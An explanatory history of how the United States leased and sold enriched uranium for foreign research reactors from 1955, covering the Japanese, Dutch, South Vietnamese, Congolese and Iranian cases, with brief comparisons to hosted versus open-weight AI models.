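# Leased nuclear fuel and take-back terms as controls on shared technology, compared with hosted AI services

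## What did the United States share, and why did the fuel need control?

From 1955 the United States supplied other countries with enriched uranium to fuel small research reactors. At first it leased the fuel. The recipient government held the uranium and ran its reactor on it, but the United States kept legal ownership and required the used fuel back. From 1964 it mostly sold the fuel, and it later let its policy of taking back used fuel lapse. Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice between letting customers use a model that stays on the company's own machines and giving them the model itself. Whether the leases hold any lesson for that choice depends on what they controlled, which depends on the material.

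The supplier was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that made, owned and distributed the country's enriched uranium until it was abolished in 1975.

### Enrichment, spent fuel and two routes to a weapon

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, variants of one element that differ in atomic weight. More than 99% of it is U-238. About 0.7% is U-235, whose nuclei split easily and can sustain a chain reaction. Enriching uranium raises the share of U-235. Most reactors need between 3.5% and 4.5%, according to Wikipedia's *Enriched uranium*, while weapon-grade material is typically above 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, classifies uranium with 20% U-235 or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU), which can be used in a weapon. Anything below 20% is low-enriched uranium (LEU), which in the IAEA's view would need further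 enrichment before it could be used in one.

A typical research reactor of the 1950s held its uranium in thin metal-clad plates, bundled into fuel elements that stood in a tank of water. Running the reactor uses up the U-235, so the operator eventually has to replace the elements. The used elements, called spent fuel, are intensely radioactive and need time to cool. They still contain uranium, as well as plutonium that forms when some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing chemically separates the uranium and plutonium from the rest.

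A government with such a reactor could obtain weapons material in two ways. It could divert fresh fuel and use the uranium, directly if it is HEU or after more enrichment if it is LEU. Or it could run the reactor, reprocess the spent fuel and keep the plutonium. The uranium left in spent HEU fuel may also still be highly enriched. In its *Record of Decision* on spent fuel from foreign research reactors, the Department of Energy (1996) objected to overseas reprocessing because it put separated HEU back into commerce.

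Lowering the enrichment closes off the uranium route to a bomb but makes the plutonium route slightly easier, because fuel with less U-235 has more U-238. In 1954, AEC staff estimated that a 30-megawatt reactor, the largest design they considered, would make less than 0.02 grams of plutonium a day on 93% fuel. On 20% fuel it would make about 0.6 grams a day, or about 220 grams in a year of uninterrupted running. A bomb takes several kilograms, so this route was slow even in a big research reactor, and slower still in the small ones that most countries could afford. Glaser (2006) counted both the fresh uranium a reactor needs and the plutonium it builds up when he reviewed the case for fuel just under 20% in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors at Various Enrichment Levels*.

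### Ownership at home, agreements abroad

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the AEC title to all "fissionable material" under United States jurisdiction, including plutonium and enriched uranium. Laboratories could hold this material, but only the AEC could own it. The AEC could distribute it, with or without charge, only in amounts too small for a bomb, and had to recall it from anyone who misused it or ignored the safety rules. Exporting it was illegal. So American researchers were in effect borrowing the government's uranium years before any foreign reactor received it.

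Eight years later the U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, kept government ownership, renamed the material "special nuclear material" and opened a way to supply it abroad. At home, every license to hold the material had to state that title stayed with the United States at all times, and the AEC could charge for use. Abroad, the AEC could distribute the material only under an agreement for cooperation, a treaty-like agreement with the recipient country. The recipient had to guarantee three things:

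- It would maintain the agreed security safeguards.
- It would not use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose.
- It would not pass the material to unauthorized persons or beyond its own jurisdiction, except as the agreement allowed.

The President had to approve each agreement and find in writing that it posed no unreasonable risk to the common defense and security. The agreement then had to remain before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days while Congress was in session.

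The ownership rule covered material within or under the jurisdiction of the United States. The section on foreign supply refers only to "distributing" material and contains no rule on who owns it afterwards. On that wording, Congress did not require the AEC to keep title to fuel in a foreign reactor. Leasing abroad looks more like the executive's choice, which is unsurprising because the AEC had never given up title at home. The domestic rule lasted until the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

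### The offer of research reactors

The foreign program grew out of Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's December 1953 proposal to the United Nations for sharing civilian nuclear technology. In August 1954 the National Security Council, the President's forum for defense policy, recommended helping selected countries build small research reactors and supplying the uranium for them. These reactors produce neutrons for experiments, medical treatment, radioisotopes and training, rather than generating electricity. Turkey was the first country to join, in May 1955. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) describes the program as a propaganda exercise that was also expected to give American firms a foothold in the later market for power reactors. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that spreading power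 reactors would spread material for weapons.

### The 1954 staff report

The Council had made its recommendation on the condition that the uranium not be of "weapons quality", a term nobody had officially defined. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed a definition in the commission's secret draft *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*.

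Hafstad cited an estimate that uranium containing less than about 5% U-235 could not support a nuclear explosion in any quantity. Information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory indicated that 10% material was unsuitable for any practical weapon. He therefore recommended treating uranium up to 10% as safe in any amount.

A program confined to 10% fuel would have been simpler to police, but the reactors would have suffered. American designs ran on 93% uranium. Redesigned for 20% fuel, they would need only 20% to 25% more U-235 to do the same work. At 10% they might need two or three times as much, with a matching rise in reactor power and a significant rise in cost. Hafstad wanted to offer 20%, and for material between 10% and 20% he proposed a limit on quantity. The total uranium held by any one country should not exceed

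M = 2 / C^1.7

where M is the mass of uranium in kilograms and C is the fraction of it that is U-235. The formula approximates how much uranium a one-kiloton weapon would take, assuming the type of design that needs least material.

For uranium enriched to 20%, C is 0.2. Raising that to the power 1.7 gives about 0.065, and 2 divided by 0.065 is about 31 kilograms. For fully enriched uranium, C is 1 and the result is 2 kilograms. Because the exponent is greater than one, a fivefold increase in enrichment reduces the mass needed for the same weapon to about a fifteenth.

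| Share of U-235 | Total uranium by the formula | U-235 contained in it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 kg | 10 kg |
| 15% | 50 kg | 7.5 kg |
| 20% | 31 kg | 6.2 kg |
| 93% | 2.3 kg | 2.1 kg |
| 100% | 2 kg | 2 kg |

The top row had no practical effect because Hafstad thought the formula was of little use at low enrichments and set no limit on 10% material. The last two rows are outside the range he proposed to export.

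This cap leaves no margin, because it equals the amount that the formula gives for one weapon. Hafstad admitted that a country holding its full allowance might in theory build a single one-kiloton bomb, though this would take "the utmost ingenuity". His quantities were strict by later standards, however. Brown and Glaser point out that the IAEA's threshold for concern is 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU, roughly 4 to 12 times the amounts that Hafstad's formula implies. He also based them on a very small explosion compared with the first atomic bombs, which yielded 15 to 20 kilotons.

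### The six-kilogram limit

The AEC wrote a quantity limit into its early research agreements. The July 1955 agreement with Argentina, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1956), allowed Argentina to hold no more than 6 kilograms of U-235 at any one time, in uranium enriched to at most 20%. At 20% enrichment, that amount of U-235 is contained in 30 kilograms of uranium, while Hafstad's formula gives 31 kilograms.

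It is a fairly good inference that one figure came from the other, since both limit what a single country holds at a given moment and the numbers nearly coincide. The Turkish agreement offers some further support. A note to *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey* (Eisenhower, 1955) summarizes a White House release that put Turkey's lease at up to 6 kilograms, drawn from 100 kilograms of U-235 that the President had approved for small research reactors abroad. Hafstad had recommended allocating exactly 100 kilograms. But the Argentine agreement gives no reason for its limit, and Brown and Glaser's history of the 1954 draft does not mention the 6 kilograms.

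The agreement was also looser than the draft. Hafstad's cap applied to everything a country held, whereas Argentina could have more than 6 kilograms if the AEC thought the extra was necessary to keep reactors running while spent elements cooled or fuel was in transit.

Reactors need refueling, which makes any cap on holdings hard to apply without such an allowance. According to Hafstad's figures, the 30-megawatt reactor, redesigned for 20% fuel, needed 5.75 kilograms of U-235 to start and had a nominal fuel cycle of 32 days. Its first load would nearly have filled a 6-kilogram quota, with replacement fuel due a month later. A one-megawatt "swimming pool" reactor, whose core sits in a large open tank, was far easier to accommodate because it needed only 3 kilograms and had a 500-day fuel cycle. In either case, the country could stay under the cap only if spent fuel left as fresh fuel arrived.

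Hafstad assumed an arrangement that suited this argument, though he did not make the argument himself. He wrote that foreign countries would buy their reactors through commercial channels and that the AEC would supply the nuclear material "on a loan basis". He included the loan as an assumption in a list of recommendations, without defending it or considering an alternative. The lease contracts that followed gave the loan arrangement legal form.

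The numerical limits did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very low-power reactors or simple experimental assemblies, and thought most of the material could be supplied at 10% enrichment or less. But buyers quickly came to prefer 20% fuel, as Brown and Glaser recount. American vendors sold several reactors based on the 30-megawatt design, typically run at about 5 megawatts. One such core held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium, so countries with more than one facility under construction, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have exceeded the cap.

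In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% ceiling and began to export weapon-grade uranium. Hafstad's formula would have allowed each country about 2 kilograms of uranium at that enrichment, too little for any reactor in the megawatt range. By 1978 exports of HEU for research reactors had reached almost 18 tons. The Department of Energy later described HEU as the fuel of the program's early years, which fits the period after 1958 better than the first agreements. Once recipients held uranium that could be used directly in a bomb, the physical limits in the 1954 draft no longer offered much protection, so the terms of supply mattered much more.

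### What there is to share in AI

In AI, the technology to share is a trained model. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. AI chips are the processors that supply this power. They are physical goods, and a buyer can use them to train or run models of its choice. Under hosted access, the weights stay on machines the provider controls, and the provider receives the user's requests and returns the answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

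## How did a fuel lease work?

The National Security Council's policy paper on peaceful atomic energy, NSC 5507/2, allowed the "sale, lease or other transfer" of material, whichever best served American interests. A progress report on that policy, written in 1957 or later and now in an online archive of the advocacy group ICAAD, describes leasing as "present policy" for research-reactor fuel abroad. By then the United States had negotiated research agreements with 33 countries, and American manufacturers had contracts for 16 reactors in 12 countries.

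Japan was one of the 33. On November 23, 1956, its ambassador in Washington, Masayuki Tani, and the acting chairman of the AEC, Harold Vance, signed a six-article lease for one reactor's fuel. The World and Japan Database's *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (1956) contains the lease and the letters the two men exchanged that day.

### Delivery

The AEC agreed to lease about 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to between 19.5% and 20%, containing 2 kilograms of U-235. The uranium was for a North American Aviation reactor to be installed at the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute in Tokai-mura. This was a solution-type reactor, which is fueled by a uranium salt dissolved in water. Japan could request more uranium under the lease only to replace significant amounts lost or destroyed by accident.

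Japan did not receive raw enriched uranium. An American contractor first made it into fuel, in these steps:

1. Japan hired the contractor and endorsed its request for uranium. The AEC then had 120 days to hand over the material at one of its own plants, in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment. The contractor needed whatever licenses the AEC required.
2. The contractor prepared the fuel. At an agreed point in the work, an analyst chosen jointly by Japan and the AEC tested samples to establish the enrichment, and the contractor certified the quantity.
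3. After 30 days' notice, the contractor delivered the fuel to an American port chosen by the AEC, which carried out the transfer and export there.
4. Japan signed a receipt at the port. The AEC accepted no responsibility for the cost of shipping.

From that receipt onward, Japan bore most of the risks of owning the uranium, although the United States remained the owner. Japan was responsible for safekeeping, for health and safety, and for all loss or destruction of the uranium, "however caused". It also agreed to cover any liability the United States might incur from the production, ownership, lease or use of the uranium after the handover.

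The 1956 lease has no clause on title. American ownership of the fuel follows from the agreement being a lease, from the duty to return the fuel, and from the mention of "ownership" in the liability clause. Later leases stated this ownership explicitly.

The enrichment range of 19.5% to 20% was narrow enough to cause trouble even over very small amounts of uranium. Fission chambers, which are neutron detectors, contain a little uranium. In May 1957 the two governments exchanged letters to allow enrichment below 19.5% in these detectors, while keeping the 20% maximum.

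### Return

Japan had to deliver all the fuel to an American port by September 30, 1960, or by the end of the lease if that came first. It could return the fuel sooner, but under one of the letters, it had to return everything at the same time unless both sides agreed otherwise. Japan paid for transport and had to let the fuel cool before shipping it.

The AEC could choose to reprocess the returned fuel itself, in which case Japan paid for the work and for transport from the port. Otherwise, Japan had to hire a contractor in the United States to turn the fuel back into uranium hexafluoride that met AEC specifications. Either way, the uranium and plutonium would be chemically separated in the United States, not in Japan.

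The two governments could agree to extend the return deadline. Japan had signed a second lease in May 1957, with the same final return date of September 30, 1960. On August 24, 1960, a counselor at the Japanese embassy proposed moving that date to September 30, 1968, and the AEC agreed the same day. A new ten-year agreement for cooperation had by then replaced the 1955 one, so the lease still had a legal basis.

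That extension did not cover the first lease, although the first lease also allowed a later date by agreement. The lease that Japan signed in May 1961 explicitly left the first one in force. This is weak evidence that Japan still had the fuel, because the first lease was to last as long as the agreement for cooperation and could have remained in force after Japan returned everything it had borrowed.

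### The bill

Japan owed two main charges for the uranium. The use charge was 4% a year of the value of the enriched uranium at delivery. The "consumption and depletion" charge made up the difference between what Japan had received and what it sent back:

consumption charge = value at delivery − value at return

The lease valued the fuel using the AEC's published schedule of prices for uranium at various enrichments, rather than fixing a price itself. The schedule in force when Japan received the fuel also applied when Japan returned it, so a price change in between did not affect the bill.

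The progress report in the ICAAD archive gives a charge of about $16 a gram for uranium enriched to 20%, down from the $25 announced in August 1955. It does not specify whether the charge is per gram of uranium or per gram of the U-235 in it, which changes the value of the fuel by a factor of five. A newspaper report of the earlier announcement, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, gives the $25 as the price of "a gramme of contained U-235". Since the progress report compares the two prices, the $16 was almost certainly for contained U-235 as well. The fuel for Tokai-mura was therefore worth about $32,000.

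Suppose Japan kept the leased fuel for three years and returned it with 20 grams of U-235 missing. Both figures are made up for illustration.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Value at delivery | 2,000 g × $16 | $32,000 |
| Use charge for one year | 4% of $32,000 | $1,280 |
| Use charge for three years | 3 × $1,280 | $3,840 |
| Charge for the missing U-235 | 20 g × $16 | $320 |
| Total owed for the uranium | $3,840 + $320 | $4,160 |

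The $320 is exact if someone spilled 100 grams of the uranium, since the rest would still be 20% enriched. If the reactor burned 20 grams of U-235 instead, the charge would be slightly higher, because the AEC set a lower price for less enriched uranium and Japan would return about 9,980 grams of uranium containing 1,980 grams of U-235, an enrichment of 19.8%. Apart from this difference in enrichment, the formula treated burned, spilled and stolen fuel the same.

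The arrangement resembled a loan of $32,000 at 4% interest, with the principal repaid in uranium and any shortfall in cash. The use charge stayed the same as the fuel burned up, unlike interest on a falling balance. It continued while the spent fuel cooled and stopped only when a contractor in the United States received the fuel for reprocessing. If the AEC reprocessed the fuel itself, the charge ran until the work was finished or the normal time for it had passed. The charge was only about $3.50 a day, so Japan had little financial reason to return the fuel quickly.

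Fabrication, shipping, reprocessing and half the cost of the laboratory tests came on top of the $4,160. The tests mattered because even a small error could noticeably change the bill. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in measuring the enrichment of 10 kilograms of uranium amounts to 10 grams of U-235, or $160, which is half the loss in the example.

Tani and Vance had not had time to find a suitable analyst. They agreed in their letters that, if no commercial laboratory was available, the two sides would select one of the private organizations that ran AEC sites, such as Union Carbide at Oak Ridge. The amount Japan owed the AEC could then depend on measurements by one of the AEC's own contractors, though Japan would have had a say in choosing the contractor.

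### Plutonium and the American courts

In the letters, Japan also agreed to receive "no credit or payment" for the plutonium that formed in the fuel or for by-product materials, because the quantity would be small. It accepted this for the 1956 lease only and reserved its position for later ones.

This was less generous than the general policy in the progress report, under which the United States promised to buy plutonium made from its fuel at $12 a gram and to use it only for peaceful purposes. Japan was giving up little money, so its reservation looks like an effort to avoid a precedent. The letter concerned payment and gave Japan no right to keep the plutonium, which would leave the country in the spent fuel.

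Article V of the lease barred members of Congress from sharing in the contract or its benefits, as American law required. The letter also records an understanding that this article was not meant to put Japan under the jurisdiction of American courts without its consent. The letter does not apply that understanding to the rest of the lease.

The lease names no court or arbitrator for disputes and sets no specific penalty for keeping the fuel past the deadline. If Japan had refused to return the fuel, the United States would have had a clear contractual claim but no agreed place to bring it.

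### What came from the agreement for cooperation

The lease left weapons use and inspection to the agreement for cooperation that the two governments had signed on November 14, 1955. None of the lease's six articles forbids Japan to use the uranium in a weapon or gives American inspectors a right to enter the reactor building. The lease was subject to all the "terms, conditions, provisions, and guaranties" of the agreement and referred to it for the rules on safekeeping.

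The agreement had to contain the guarantees that the 1954 Act required, including the peaceful-use promise. The lease added the practical and financial terms, most importantly a date by which the fuel had to leave the country. A sale under the same agreement could have retained that promise without the return date or the yearly charge.

The 1956 lease lasted until the agreement for cooperation, or whatever replaced it, expired or was terminated, and Japan then had to return the fuel. The lease had no clause allowing the AEC to cancel it if Japan broke a promise. To recall the fuel early on those grounds, the United States would apparently have had to end the whole agreement.

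### The general lease of 1961

By 1961 Japan needed uranium for several experiments, and a separate short contract for each reactor was becoming impractical. The *Special Nuclear Material Lease Agreement* (World and Japan Database, 1961), signed on May 19, was a standing contract with 22 articles. Japan ordered material on a US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) form, and the lease's terms applied to each order the AEC accepted, though it had no obligation to accept any. The terms covered plutonium and uranium-233 as well as enriched uranium, and an appendix named three facilities at Tokai-mura.

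Ownership was now covered in a separate article, under which title to all leased material would "at all times be and remain in the United States" unless the parties agreed otherwise. The United States would keep title even if a reactor burned so much U-235 that the uranium no longer counted as special nuclear material. Japan would then continue to lease the uranium, at the lower price of natural or depleted uranium.

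Japan could not blend leased material without the AEC's written consent. Mixing uranium enriched to 20% with natural uranium would produce a larger quantity of less enriched, less valuable material, and the AEC could not get back what it had lent. If the AEC consented, Japan had to pay for the loss in value, just as if it had used up that much fuel.

The 1961 lease also replaced the single calculation at the end with a running account. The AEC debited the value of each delivery, credited material that Japan returned or paid for, and calculated the use charge from the daily balance. If the Tokai-mura fuel had been in such an account, a payment of $320 for 20 missing grams would have cut the balance to $31,680. At 4%, the yearly charge would have fallen from $1,280 to about $1,267.

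Price changes mattered much more. Whenever the AEC changed its price schedule, it revalued all the material still on the account. If an account had held 2,000 grams of U-235 when the price dropped from $25 to $16 a gram, the balance would have fallen from $50,000 to $32,000, and a 4% annual use charge from $2,000 to $1,280. Under the 1956 terms, the borrower would have kept paying $2,000. Under the new method, an equal price rise would have increased the charge by the same amount. The AEC could also change the use charge rate on 30 days' notice.

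To support the account, Japan had to report its stocks, transfers and losses, and let the AEC inspect the records. An umpire settled disputes over the measurement of material shipped directly between Japan and the AEC, and the side whose figure was further from the umpire's paid the fee.

The lease gave the AEC firmer grounds for ending the loan. It terminated automatically if the agreement for cooperation expired, ended or was suspended. Either party could also cancel it if the other failed to meet its obligations under the lease or the agreement, which filled the gap in the 1956 text. In each case Japan had to return the material unless the parties agreed otherwise. A transfer to another country with the AEC's consent counted as a return.

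The spent fuel provisions were more practical than before. Japan normally had to have the fuel processed at a plant acceptable to the AEC and return the uranium as purified hexafluoride. But if no such plant was available, or processing would cost more than the recovered material was worth, the AEC would accept the fuel unprocessed. Japan could then pay the AEC to process it, or pay the full value of the material plus a charge for handling, storage or disposal.

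A borrower who chose the second option would pay the price of the fuel without owning it. Japan evidently noticed, because under a side letter the parties would consider a sale in that situation. A sale was expected to present "no difficulty" as long as the AEC kept its policy of selling enriched uranium for use in reactors. So the phrase "at all times" applied only until the two sides agreed on a sale. The same letter repeated the 1956 understanding about American courts, again only for the article on members of Congress.

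### The Dutch leases

The Dutch government published a longer set of contracts in its treaty series, the Tractatenblad, as *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (1965). It contains five uranium leases, signed between March 1960 and June 1963, and one lease of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. Most of the uranium was HEU, enriched to about 90%, but the Dutch contracts from December 1960 onward closely match the Japanese lease of 1961, which suggests that the AEC used a standard form regardless of enrichment.

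The first Dutch lease, like the first Japanese one, had no title clause. After nine months, a new lease replaced it and stated that title stayed with the United States. Unlike Japan's, the first Dutch lease gave credit for recoverable plutonium. The credit was probably worth very little, since 90% enriched fuel yields little plutonium. The AEC could also refuse any credit if reprocessing cost more than the recovered material was worth.

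All five uranium leases placed the contract under the law that applied to US government contracts, and three of them sent factual disputes to a board of three arbitrators. The Japanese leases had neither provision.

The uranium leases were stricter than the heavy-water lease, which let the Netherlands either return the heavy water or pay for it and take title. The AEC could insist on getting the heavy water back only if the lease ended because of a breach or because the agreement for cooperation had ended. None of the uranium leases gave the borrower a general right to keep usable enriched uranium by paying for it.

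Like Japan's 1956 lease, the heavy-water lease relied on the agreement for cooperation for safeguards, in this case Articles XII and XIII of the Dutch agreement. The uranium lease of June 1963 put inspection into the contract itself. It allowed the AEC to examine the leased material and the buildings where the Netherlands used or stored it, take samples and check the inventory. The Netherlands had to keep leased material physically separate from its other nuclear material and promptly return anything it could not use for the intended purpose. The stated purpose of the inventory checks was to verify the borrower's reports, but a lender auditing valuable property would want much the same access as an inspector looking for diversion.

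An appendix to the August 1962 lease lists the material shipped and returned under the earlier contracts. In February and April 1957, the United States shipped about 23.9 kilograms of uranium, enriched to 19.64%, for a reactor listed as HOR. The Netherlands returned 1.35 kilograms in August 1957 and the remaining 22.5 kilograms in August 1961. Apart from a separate item of less than 3 grams, the recorded weights of uranium shipped and returned match to a hundredth of a gram.

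So the duty to return leased fuel was more than a formality in this case. But the list shows the same enrichment for the returned uranium as for the original shipments. Either the fuel had barely been used in a reactor or the AEC had carried over the old figure. If the fuel was nearly unused, returning it would have been far easier than returning spent fuel.

The same appendix lists shipments for other Dutch reactors since June 1960, containing about 17.4 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to roughly 90%. It lists no returns yet. The total was nearly three times the 6 kilograms that Argentina's 1955 agreement normally allowed, and that agreement did not permit enrichment that high.

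## What did ownership and the duty to return add to other controls?

The agreement for cooperation contained the peaceful-use promise and provided for most of the inspection, whether the fuel was leased or sold. The fair comparison for a lease is therefore a sale with the same promise and inspection. The AEC made such a sale to South Vietnam in 1967.

South Vietnam wanted two extra fuel elements for its research reactor at Dalat, containing about 360 grams of uranium enriched to about 20%. Under the contract in the IAEA's *Texte des instruments relatifs à l'aide de l'Agence* (1968), the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) supplied the fuel through the IAEA. Title passed to the IAEA when the fuel left American jurisdiction, and immediately afterwards to South Vietnam. At the listed price of $2.252 a gram, the fuel cost about $811, though the AEC could waive some or all of that as a gift. Leasing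 it would have cost about $39 a year at 4.75%, the annual use charge that an AEC official quoted to the U.S. Congress in 1962.

South Vietnam promised not to use the fuel, the reactor or any plutonium made in it for military purposes, and it accepted IAEA inspection. The supply contract set no date for returning anything. Unlike Japan's leases, it provided for arbitration, with the President of the International Court of Justice appointing an arbitrator if one side failed to choose its own.

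### Which functions needed title?

Ownership and the duty to return could serve five purposes:

| Function | Fuel lease | Sale with inspection and a peaceful-use promise |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to recall the fuel | On a set date, or when the agreement for cooperation ended | Only after a breach |
| Limit on spent fuel abroad | Borrower had to return it | None |
| Removal of plutonium | Left the country in the spent fuel | Normally stayed, under inspection |
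| Reason to keep accounts | Billing and safeguards | Safeguards |
| Bar on resale and reprocessing | Lender's refusal, plus the agreement's terms | The agreement's terms |

A supplier could recall fuel after a breach without owning it. The 1967 arrangement applied Article XII of the IAEA's statute, which lets the agency withdraw material it has supplied if a state breaks its undertakings and fails to correct the problem. The lease added a right to recall fuel on a date agreed in advance, even if the borrower had done nothing wrong. The United States could therefore ask for its property back without accusing anyone, which was useful diplomatically. A sale could also have included a return date, but a buyer who had paid the full price would presumably have wanted a refund.

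For spent fuel and plutonium, the useful term was the duty to return, which a seller could also have written into a contract. Without it, spent fuel could sit at a reactor indefinitely. Venezuela's research reactor shut down in the early 1990s, but American officials didn't remove its roughly 13.5 kilograms of uranium until 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

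The plutonium mattered less in reactors this small. AEC staff figures from 1954 imply that a one-megawatt reactor running nonstop on 20% enriched fuel would make about 7 grams of plutonium a year, so producing enough for a bomb would take centuries. Power reactors make far more, but the AEC was already giving up ownership of fuel for some of them. An AEC official told Congress in 1962 that it sold fuel outright for European power reactors outside a joint program with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The AEC made no commitment to buy the plutonium from those reactors. On paper, Article XII also let the IAEA require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it.

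The AEC needed accounts of leased fuel to calculate the bill, but inspection also required them. For the Dalat reactor, the IAEA kept an inventory of the reactor, its fuel and any nuclear material produced there, based on South Vietnam's reports, and sent the government a copy every twelve months. Unlike the AEC's lease account, this inventory did not depend on who owned the fuel.

The United States could restrict resale and reprocessing even after it had sold the fuel. In December 1958 Belgium bought about 10 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium from the United States for a reactor in Léopoldville, now Kinshasa, in what was then the Belgian Congo. In 1962, more than three years after the sale, Belgium gave the fuel to the newly independent Congo. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement for the transfer of title to enriched uranium* (1963) records that the United States approved the gift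 on the understanding that the fuel and reactor would come under an IAEA project.

Reprocessing worked in much the same way. A 1962 amendment to the Euratom agreement allowed European plants to reprocess American uranium with United States approval. The AEC was then reviewing the design of one such plant, Eurochemic in Belgium, to make sure inspectors could apply safeguards there. These rights to approve or refuse applied to fuel that the AEC was selling.

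The one clear advantage of a lease over an ordinary sale was that the borrower had to return the fuel by a known date. The lender's ownership of the fuel made that duty easier to justify and gave the lender a second ground for refusing a resale. A sale with inspection could provide most of the other controls.

### Possession and the next load

The recipient held the fuel on its own territory, so the United States could not simply collect it if the recipient refused to return it. Removing reactor fuel takes trained people, heavy containers and a route out of the country. Even with a stronger title clause, the United States would have needed either the host government's cooperation or control of the site.

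A supplier could also apply pressure by withholding the next load of fuel. This threat could be serious for a heavily used reactor, such as the 30-megawatt design with its 32-day fuel cycle. But leasing gave no advantage here, because a seller could make the same threat. The duty to return fuel helped only indirectly, by making it harder for the recipient to build up a reserve.

The threat was much weaker against a small reactor. The one in Léopoldville started at 50 kilowatts, as Voice of America reported, and Belgium's purchase contained about 1,988 grams of U-235. A reactor uses up roughly 1.25 grams of U-235 for each megawatt-day of operation. Running nonstop for a year, this one would have used:

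0.05 MW × 365 days × 1.25 g = about 23 g

That is a little over 1% of the fuel. A reactor needs new fuel long before it has burned all its U-235, but at this rate it could keep running for years after a supplier refused further deliveries.

The threat would also be weaker if another country could supply the fuel instead. It was weakest in the case that worried the United States most, because a government that had decided to use its fuel in a weapon would not care much about the next delivery for research.

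### Dalat, 1975

South Vietnam owned the two fuel elements it acquired under the 1967 contract. It is less clear who owned the original fuel, which the United States sent in 1962. The Las Vegas Sun's *DOE reveals Vietnam plutonium mistake* (1997) describes this material as "transferred" to the South Vietnamese government, which could mean a loan, a gift or a sale. The two countries had extended their agreement for cooperation in June 1974, so the wider legal arrangement was still in force.

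In March 1975, as communist forces approached, the reactor's director went to the American embassy in Saigon and reminded officials that the site held plutonium and enriched uranium. Officials there had apparently not been thinking about it. Two American engineers, Wally Hendrickson and John Horan, volunteered to fetch the material. They flew in with special handling equipment, worked for two days, and flew out with the fuel hours before Dalat fell.

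The program description for BBC World Service's *Vietnam War* says American officials had also discussed bombing the reactor as a last resort. It calls the fuel weapons-grade, and the Las Vegas newspaper calls it highly enriched. Both accounts probably exaggerate, at least for the two elements in the 1967 contract, because their uranium was only about 20% enriched.

The United States was able to remove the fuel because the South Vietnamese still controlled the city and its airfield, and the man in charge of the reactor wanted the fuel removed. A few days later it would have had neither advantage, regardless of the contract terms.

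The engineers also took the wrong container, a mistake that no contract could have prevented. They had come for 80 grams of plutonium but left with polonium, which is radioactive but cannot fuel a bomb. The Seattle Times' *U.S. Lost Plutonium In Vietnam* (1997) reports that nobody tested the container and discovered the error until 1979. The American government then did not follow up the discovery or properly notify the IAEA. An Energy Department official found the records in 1996, and investigators concluded that the plutonium was probably still at Dalat. Eighty grams is about a hundredth of what a crude bomb needs, and about as much as a one-megawatt reactor on 20% fuel would produce in eleven years of continuous operation.

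The loss of American fuel did not close the reactor for good either. By June 1981 Vietnam had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA for Soviet fuel (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement of 12 June 1981*, 1982). That fuel included highly enriched uranium (HEU), more highly enriched than the uranium the AEC sold to Dalat in 1967. According to the IAEA, Vietnam sent about 4 kilograms of fresh HEU to Russia in 2007, and later more than 10 kilograms in spent fuel.

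### Tehran after 1979

The United States supplied the five-megawatt Tehran research reactor through the IAEA under agreements that took effect in May and June 1967, according to the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments connected with the Agency's Assistance to Iran* (1967). It is uncertain whether the United States kept title to the fuel. The Dalat contract, signed a few months later, was a sale, but the AEC had also leased fuel through the IAEA, as in a 1965 contract for Uruguay published by the United Nations.

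After the 1979 revolution, the American fuel stayed in Iran. The new government was hostile, and the United States had no access to the reactor. Whether Iran had leased or bought the fuel made no practical difference, because the United States could not have enforced its ownership under a lease.

Iran remained subject to IAEA inspection under a broader safeguards agreement it had concluded in 1974, the part of the arrangement that did not depend on relations with the supplier.

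Withholding fuel had more effect than legal ownership did, though it did not end the reactor program. Iran found a replacement supplier in Argentina. The contract, reproduced in the IAEA's *Additional Supply Agreement* (1990), took effect on December 9, 1988, almost ten years after the revolution. It provided for 115.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to about 19.9%, according to the United Nations Treaty Series. An IAEA project budgeted for 1991 and 1992 helped Iran convert the reactor from highly enriched uranium to the new fuel. Losing American supply probably delayed Iran, and the replacement fuel was less useful for weapons than the original.

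### The missing rods in Kinshasa

Ownership is clearest in the case of the Kinshasa reactor. The Congo had owned the first load of fuel outright since Belgium donated it in 1962. In 1971 the AEC agreed to supply about 14.5 kilograms more uranium so the operators could raise the reactor's power from 250 to 1,000 kilowatts. The contract, in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance* (1971), required payment of the full price except for any part the AEC chose to donate. The uranium was worth about $32,000 at the listed rate. The contract set no yearly use charge, so its terms were those of a sale or gift rather than a lease.

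Two unused fuel rods later disappeared. According to Voice of America, an IAEA spokesman said the agency had known since the mid-1970s that they were missing, and officials in Italy had recovered one. The nuclear center in Kinshasa called the report "false" and "absurd". But its director told reporters that the rods might have vanished when his predecessor lent out keys, according to a second Voice of America report.

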